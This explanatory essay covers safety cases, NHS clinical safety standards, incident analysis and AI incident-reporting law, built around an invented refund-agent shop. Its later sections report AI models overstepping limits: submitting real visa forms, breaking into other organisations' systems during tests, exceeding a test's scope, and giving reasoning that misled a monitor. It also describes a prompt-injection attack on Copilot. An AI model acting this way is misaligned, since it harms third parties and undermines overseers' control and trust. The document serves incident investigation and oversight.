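A safety case written for one configuration can become wrong without anyone noticing. Denney, Pai and Habli coined the term "dynamic safety case" for one that its owners keep checking against the running system. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes the purpose as detecting drift, a gradual departure from the level of risk approved at launch. UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles, already requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the case may no longer hold (*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, 2024).

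The obvious indicators for the shop are the quantities its calculation assumes: the share of refund calls that time out, the number of long conversations, the average size of a refund and the number of duplicates found each night. Each needs a threshold at which the owner reopens the case. If the true failure rate were exactly 0.1%, the shop would average two double refunds a week from long conversations, but chance alone would produce three or more in about a third of weeks, so a threshold of three would cause many false alarms. Six or more would occur by chance in fewer than 2% of weeks, and six double refunds cost about 240 euros, so a threshold of six would warn the shop before it reached its limit. The shop should still investigate every double refund individually.

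*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a way for software to adjust the confidence in a claim as evidence for and against it arrives. It also describes earlier work by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, who start with possible challenges to a case and work out what to monitor to detect each one. The shop can work out what to monitor from its table of defeaters, without the mathematics.

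### Health software in England

Organisations that supply or use health software in England already work with safety cases. The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to organisations that deploy the software, such as hospitals. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that a manufacturer has to manage clinical risks, maintain safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The officer's work can include running hazard workshops and judging whether the evidence shows that a risk is under control, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*.

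The two main documents are a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires the log to track each hazard from discovery through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with version numbers or dates. The report contains the argument that the product is acceptably safe in its clinical setting, and much of the evidence comes from the log. If the shop kept a hazard log, one row would cover the hazard that the system treats a paid refund as unpaid. The row would list the possible causes, the controls, the remaining risk and a link to entry R-014. Unlike a collection of failure entries, the log would also include hazards that have never led to a failure.

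NHS guidance requires manufacturers to share the report with the organisation that deploys the product. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices, manufacturers can keep their risk files private and disclose only the remaining risks. The NHS requirement lets an English hospital read the supplier's argument before relying on it, a right that few buyers of AI agents have.

### Building on a supplier's case

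Concentric's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* shows how a supplier's safety case can become part of a deployer's. Concentric sells software for recording patients' consent to treatment. Its hazard log identifies the controls that only the hospital can put in place, and the hospital copies these into its own report. This division makes sense because Concentric knows its software and the hospital knows its staff. But the template also provides the conclusion that the software is appropriate for clinical use at the hospital, with a blank for the hospital's name. If a hospital fills in the blank without checking its local controls, nobody has shown that the conclusion is true there.

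The refund agent depends on two suppliers, and the payment company can make the more useful claim. It can promise to pay only once if it receives the same key twice within a stated time. This promise is precise and testable, and the shop can put it directly under goal 2. The shop then only has to show that its tool sends the right key and does not retry after the key expires.

A claim about the model is much harder to reuse. Suppose the model company has a well-supported case that its model follows instructions in 99% of test conversations. The shop might want to conclude that the worker will pass 99% of unanswered refunds to an employee. That step could fail for several reasons:

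- The supplier tested the model in another harness, and results often don't carry over.
- The failures in the other 1% may be concentrated in long conversations after a timeout.
- The supplier may replace the model, while the shop's case still refers to the old one.
- If the shop uses the same model to check the worker's refunds, both may misread the same message.

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) does not count evidence from one deployment towards a claim about another. This strict rule is safer than assuming that all evidence transfers, but a small shop can't repeat all of a model company's tests. A reasonable compromise is to use the supplier's case to decide what to test, and to rely on it only for claims that the shop's argument would hold without. With the repaired refund tool, for example, the shop can expect very few double refunds even if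 the worker always ignores its instructions.

No supplier's case will cover how its part works with the other suppliers' parts, so only the shop can make that argument. Both suppliers' claims could have been true of the original configuration, and the agent still paid twice.

### Whether safety cases reduce harm

Buhl and colleagues support safety cases but acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but many have built careers on them. Better evidence is hard to get because the accidents that safety cases are meant to prevent are rare, and an industry that introduces safety cases often changes its inspections, training and equipment as well. If accidents then decline, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

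England's health standards don't fill the gap yet. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* used freedom of information requests in early 2025 to ask NHS organisations which of their technologies had the required reports. It counted a technology as fully assured if it had a report under both standards. This count doesn't measure whether the arguments in the reports are sound or whether patients are safer. NHS England is reviewing both standards, and its consultation closed in September 2026.

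A more modest but better-supported benefit of writing a safety case is that it exposes unstated assumptions. *Artificial intelligence in health care* quotes the Health Foundation, a British charity, on this point. The refund case, for example, exposed the gap between long conversations and all conversations, although a careful engineer might have found it without a diagram.

The shop can also check its case sooner than the operator of a nuclear plant, who may wait decades for a serious accident to test a claim. It has predicted a weekly loss, and within a few weeks it can tell from the payment company's records whether the prediction was badly wrong.

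## Recording incidents and near misses

In this invented example, the shop's nightly comparison finds another double refund in January, weeks after the repair. A customer had reported one broken lamp. The refund call timed out, and the restarted worker opened a second claim for the same lamp. The new claim got a new idempotency key, so the payment company treated the request as a separate refund and paid another 60 euros. The safety case allowed for a few double refunds a week, but nobody had expected this one.

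The on-call engineer should first preserve the evidence. Before anyone edits a prompt, the engineer should suspend automatic deletion for the run, save its trace and configuration, and copy the order record and the payment company's list as they stand. The engineer should also write to the model company the same day, because only that company knows whether it has replaced the model it sells as "standard", and its logs may expire.

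Unlike a failure entry, which describes a pattern, an incident record describes one event. It needs to include when the second payment went out, when somebody noticed, when the failure stopped, and whom the shop informed. Some of these times will be guesses, so each should have a label such as "known", "estimated" or "unknown". The January refund also needs its own failure entry because the repair for R-014 didn't prevent it.

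### Three groups of factors

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods that aviation and other industries use to study human error. They sort the possible causes of an incident into three groups:

- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the harness.
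- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular deployment. They include the definition of the task, the tools, and the information available to the agent.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

The groups form a chain. System and contextual factors set up a cognitive error, which comes last before the harm. For the January refund, an investigator could start with these hypotheses:

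| Group | Hypothesis | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The supplier replaced the model, and the new version opens claims more readily | The supplier's change log |
| System | The harness doesn't show the restarted worker the existing claim | Harness code; the full text sent to the model |
| Contextual | The refund tool timed out | The tool's log |
| Cognitive, observation | The worker had the first claim in its prompt and overlooked it | The full text sent to the model; its reasoning and reply |
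| Cognitive, understanding | The worker took the customer's second message for a report of another lamp | The same |

Several of these can be true at once, and each points to a different repair. The boundary between the groups is sometimes unclear. For example, Ezell and colleagues note that a reward used in training is part of the system but also encodes a task. They advise choosing whichever group helps most in finding a correction. This is sensible, but two investigators may then file the same factor differently.

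The framework produces hypotheses that others must test. Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show the limits of public information. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognized the difference and obeyed anyway. The public advisories fit both explanations. Without the logs, outsiders couldn't tell which was right or whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

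### What to report and what to keep

Ezell and colleagues name three kinds of record that can test the hypotheses, and separate what belongs in an incident report from what the company should keep in case an investigator asks for it:

| Kind of record | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that reveal nothing private | All inputs and outputs of every model and harness component, with times and anonymised user and session labels |
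| System documentation | Exact model and system version, settings such as the random seed, links to public model or system cards | Training details, test results, and a log of changes to the model and harness |
| Tool information | Each tool's name, version, possible actions, access requirements and instructions | The calls the agent attempted, the results and errors, the credentials it used, and the tool's state before and after |

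The activity logs are the hardest to replace because investigators have little other evidence of a cognitive error. The logs record the model's reasoning, replies and actions, which can help identify system, contextual and cognitive factors. System documentation mainly helps with system factors, and tool information mainly helps with contextual ones. Severe incidents may also justify giving investigators access to the harness code or the model itself so that they can rerun the event.

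For the January refund, the report could include the two payments and their times, the configuration, the timeout and a redacted extract showing the second claim. The customer's name, the full conversation and the shop's prompts would stay in the retained file. That file is useful only if the shop can connect its parts, so redaction has to leave the claim numbers and run identifiers intact.

Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for a default period and extending it when an incident needs investigation. They cite Anthropic's 2025 practice of keeping customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies. They also suggest longer periods for agents in riskier settings, including agents that can make purchases.

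The refund agent is in such a setting, and 30 days would be too short for it because a customer may dispute a refund months later. The shop could delete most conversation text after 90 days and keep the refund tool's log, which contains little private information, for two years. Neither limit would apply while an incident is open.

Some suppliers offer approved customers a "zero data retention" agreement, under which the supplier normally stores no inputs or outputs. This protects the shop's customers, but Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that it may rule out a full investigation. A shop that signs such an agreement should keep its own copy of everything it sends to the model and gets back.

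### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described four kinds of unintended action that Claude models took on other organisations' websites and systems, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have.

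The visa applications became public through other accounts. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports a State Department official's statement that a test model had submitted one application in May and 19 in August. The model used the public form for non-immigrant visas, and the department processed none of the applications. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) adds that the applications were incomplete and that practice environments had failed to load. Cross's article is a secondary source, but the loading failure fits a pattern in Anthropic's report. A Korean summary of that report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (Park, 2026), says that a model that couldn't open a practice form went to the real one.

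Because Anthropic's report names no agency, readers can't reliably match its details to the visa applications. Sorted by the framework, the published accounts support some factors and leave important questions open:

| Factor | What the accounts support | Question for an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Tools (contextual) | The practice form failed, and live internet access let the model reach the real one | Did the model receive an error message? |
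| Task definition (contextual) | Anthropic thinks clearer targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures | What exactly did the visa task tell the model to do? |
| Training (system) | Anthropic explains that flawed training can reward working around restrictions | Did that happen with this model? |
| Harness (system) | The applications reached the real site | Could any part of the harness have blocked them? |
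| Cognitive error | The model carried on instead of stopping | Did it miss the signs that the form was real, or notice them and submit anyway? |

The contextual factors have the best support. The last question matters most for the repair, because clearer labels on the practice site could help if the model mistook the real form for the practice one, but would do little if it recognised the real form and continued. Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has checked its security and monitoring. This works in both cases, but it doesn't help customers, whose agents need the internet and, as Anthropic notes in Park's summary, receive ambiguous tasks every day.

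The accounts also omit the total number of runs, so readers can't calculate how often an agent crosses from a practice site to a real one. Park explains that Anthropic runs a single evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times. The 19 applications would be a rate of nearly 10% if the visa task had 200 runs in August, but about 1% if it had 2,000.

Anthropic found the incidents in late September and contacted the State Department on October 8, so the May application had gone unnoticed for nearly four months or more. Anthropic evidently still had its evaluation transcripts. If it had deleted them after 30 days, it would have had the State Department's copy of the form but no way to find out why its model had filled it in.

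Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal, but the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, called the use of government systems "unauthorized and fraudulent". An incident record should state the facts first and attribute each judgement to the party that made it. In this case, the facts are that the model submitted 20 applications and the department processed none.

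### When the first account is wrong

Anthropic revised its account of a more serious group of incidents within six weeks. On July 30, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. On September 9, it reported in a new assessment that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and that these contained a fourth incident. Staff found them while collecting material for METR, which was about to investigate.

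Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing as severe. Along with the incidents found, an incident record should state which logs the company searched, how it selected them, and which it left out. A report of three incidents is much weaker evidence when the search missed a whole set of relevant transcripts.

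Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed the systems were simulated. By September, it regretted basing such strong claims on the models' own statements. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been reckless about possible harm. In the framework's terms, the July account relied mainly on a contextual factor (a misconfigured test), and the September account added cognitive errors.

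A model's stated reasoning can mislead software as well as people. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads such reasoning, the monitor would have missed the worst of the incidents because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The shop should treat the worker's explanations only as leads. It should also date each version of its own account and keep the old ones, so that readers can see what changed and why.

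Outside investigators depend on the access a company grants them. In 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief from the policy research organisation GovAI, says the voluntary investigations that followed identified concrete lessons about what developers need to change. But the investigations were limited in scope and left important questions unanswered.

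Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of Anthropic's own incidents and to let employees share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. Transcripts from other periods show whether the model behaved the same way when nothing went wrong. This access depends on an agreement with the company under investigation, and another company could refuse it.

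A second account from someone with different records can fill some gaps in the first. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions during a security test. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on October 23, alongside an independent AISI report. AISI ran the test and knew its setup. Anthropic is better placed to investigate why the model acted as it did, because it knows how it trained the model and can examine the model's internals.

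The AISI case includes a denominator. The actions occurred in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. The case also shows that fixing misconfigurations would not have been enough, which a reader of the July account could easily have missed. In Anthropic's earlier incidents, the models had internet access because of a misconfiguration. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as was normal in its tests at the time, and the model still went beyond the scope of the exercise.

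### What incident databases can count

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically collects reports from news sites and classifies them. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is its September 1 entry on Anthropic's security tests. The AI-generated summary mentions three organisations and dates the incidents to between April and July. The monitor's explanation for its classification attributes the incidents to misconfigured test environments. All of this matched the public information at the time. Eight days later, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, and gave a less reassuring explanation.

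Entries in the AI Incident Database have human editors and more fields. Incident 1499, which concerns a law firm's alleged use of AI, lists the developer, the deployer, the parties harmed, the date, two news reports and a machine-assigned risk category. It names the systems involved as "Claude Console and Large language models". A reader can't tell from this which model version the firm used, what instructions it gave or whether any tool was involved.

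Editors can't do much about this, because journalists rarely see logs and companies have little reason to publish them. Ezell and colleagues find that the database and the OECD monitor contain none of the three kinds of record that their framework needs. They also repeat an example from earlier research of two self-driving car accidents that involved the same vehicle and similar harm. One followed unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign, but a harm category such as "vehicle collision" would cover both.

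The databases can count reported events by date, sector, developer and type of harm. These counts help researchers notice a new kind of harm or find earlier cases to compare with their own. Researchers can't calculate a failure rate from them, because nobody knows how many times the systems ran without incident. A rise from one year to the next may also reflect more use or more press coverage.

It is also unclear what counts as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) asks whether repeated occurrences of the same failure are one incident or many. The visa applications could be counted as one incident, two (May and August) or 20. Anthropic counted four security incidents across seven runs because it treated four attacks on the same target as one incident. A database should therefore record the number of events separately from the number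 of incidents.

Labelling incidents raises similar difficulties. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes because reasonable people can classify the same incident differently. One scheme covers technical causes and marks each label as "known" or "potential", which suits evidence from press reports. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database, so a search by cause will miss unlabelled entries.

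An internal post-mortem has the opposite strengths. In its account of the Claude Code decline, for example, Anthropic named three changes and the dates each was in force. But the company decides what to leave out, and companies rarely describe their failures in comparable terms. A database entry would combine some advantages of both if it linked to the post-mortem and copied the date and configuration into searchable fields. The entry should also keep the press reports, which may contain facts the company omitted, as happened with the visa applications.

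### Templates for incident reports

Standard forms could bring more technical detail into shared records. Sidhu and colleagues compare templates from three organisations:

| Template | System involved | Cause | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Product identification and software version | "What went wrong with the system?" and its likely cause; the root cause can follow in a final report | Type and severity, mainly for users |
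| OECD | Context of use, degree of autonomy, whether several systems interacted | Direct cause or contributing factor; categories such as human error and overreliance; failures of data, model or system | Type and severity, for a wider range of people and groups |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | System cards, model cards and datasheets | Detailed categories from the start | Also frequency and whether the harm can be remedied |

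The OECD form would have the most suitable fields for recording the January refund, which involved several interacting parts. The Commission's two-stage approach is better for timing, because the shop knows the payments and the timeout on the first day but may wait weeks to learn whether the supplier changed the model. A form that required a full causal classification immediately would encourage the shop to guess.

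Even simple forms need to define their fields. One of the Commission's fields is the date the incident ended, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that this could mean the day the company repaired the system or the day the harm stopped. For the refund agent, those could be the day the shop switched off restarts and the day it recovered the customer's extra 60 euros.

### What the law requires

Current AI laws mostly require reports of severe harm. Sidhu and colleagues set out the main definitions and deadlines:

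| Law | Events to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury after unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights or loss of control of the model; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception by a model that undermines its developer's controls and materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

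New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

The shop's double refund would not qualify under any of these definitions, and a thousand such refunds would qualify only if the loss counted as serious harm to property. That seems reasonable for the refund agent, whose operator bears most of the loss. Excluding events at the companies that build the most advanced models is harder to defend. According to GovAI, California officials said that the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold. The events listed in SB 53 don't obviously include the visa applications or a break-in at another company that injures nobody.

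OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but GovAI notes that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. The third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI committed signatories to report a root cause analysis and the chain of events, as far as they could reconstruct it. Ezell and colleagues observed in 2025 that the EU had not yet said how to carry out such an analysis or which records to base it on. Without that guidance, a company could meet the requirement by naming one plausible cause and giving no evidence that removing it would have prevented the incident.

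In the United States, the Super Intelligence Force responded to Anthropic's October disclosure by telling AI companies that reporting incidents immediately and repairing the harm is "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not specify penalties or how the government would enforce the demand.

### Near misses, privacy and cost

Sidhu and colleagues found that neither the OECD's definition of an incident nor the EU's definition of a serious incident covers near misses, though the OECD's separate "hazard" category does. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them in its working definition. Other high-risk industries record near misses systematically because they are more common than accidents and can expose the same weaknesses without anyone getting hurt.

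GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends rules on which data developers must preserve, and independent investigations of sufficiently serious events. The visa applications are a reason to cover evaluations, since a law limited to released products would have missed them. They are also a reason to require data preservation, because Anthropic learned about the May application only by reading old transcripts.

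Privacy is a serious objection to keeping more data, because transcripts can contain medical details, passwords and private messages. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify people even in anonymised data. This is a better argument for restricting access than for deleting everything. A company can lock the full logs, record who opens them and give investigators only the runs they need. A security breach would still expose more people if logs are kept for longer, so the retention period should depend on what the agent can do, and should be longer for an agent that pays refunds than for one that suggests recipes.

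Companies have a reason to write less, because an honest report may help a customer sue or a regulator impose a fine. Ezell and colleagues note that developers already have poor incentives to share some of their findings. GovAI proposes testing a "safe harbour", which would protect companies that report early and candidly from some legal consequences. The protection would have to be narrow, because if reporting a failure also cancelled the claims of the people it harmed, companies would have an incentive to report failures instead of fixing them.

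The strongest objection to mandatory near-miss reports is the burden they would create, because nobody has a clear rule for what counts as a near miss. Sidhu and colleagues expect a wider reporting duty to strain companies and authorities, especially if people have to read every report. A common compromise is to make only reports of severe cases mandatory. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes a supporter of a federal database who would require reports of deaths, infrastructure failures and threats from weapons of mass destruction, and leave near-miss reports voluntary. The article's example of a failure is an agent that bought eggs when its user only wanted to know the price. Reporting that failure would be voluntary under this plan.

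Voluntary reporting is adequate for minor incidents, but it is less convincing for developers of the most advanced models, whose near misses may be the only warning before a severe incident. GovAI's stricter rule makes sense for this small group of companies, which have the resources to follow it. CSET suggests sending reports to an independent body and creating a board to investigate significant incidents, so that the company involved doesn't decide alone what the lessons are.

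In the refund agent example, the shop's refund tool now rejects about 30 duplicate requests a week (all figures here are invented). If every rejection counted as a near miss and took two hours to write up, writing the reports would take more than one full-time employee, and they would contain almost nothing new. The safeguard worked as planned in these cases, so an automatic weekly count is enough. If the count jumps from 30 to 90, the shop should find out what changed.

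The shop should write a full report when a safeguard failed and only luck prevented the harm, as when an employee happens to notice a second refund in the queue and cancels it. The report needs the same trace, configuration and timeline as one for a real double payment. It should also record who noticed and how, because people report many of the incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. An employee who expects blame may cancel the refund and tell nobody, so the form should be short and the shop should thank people for using it.
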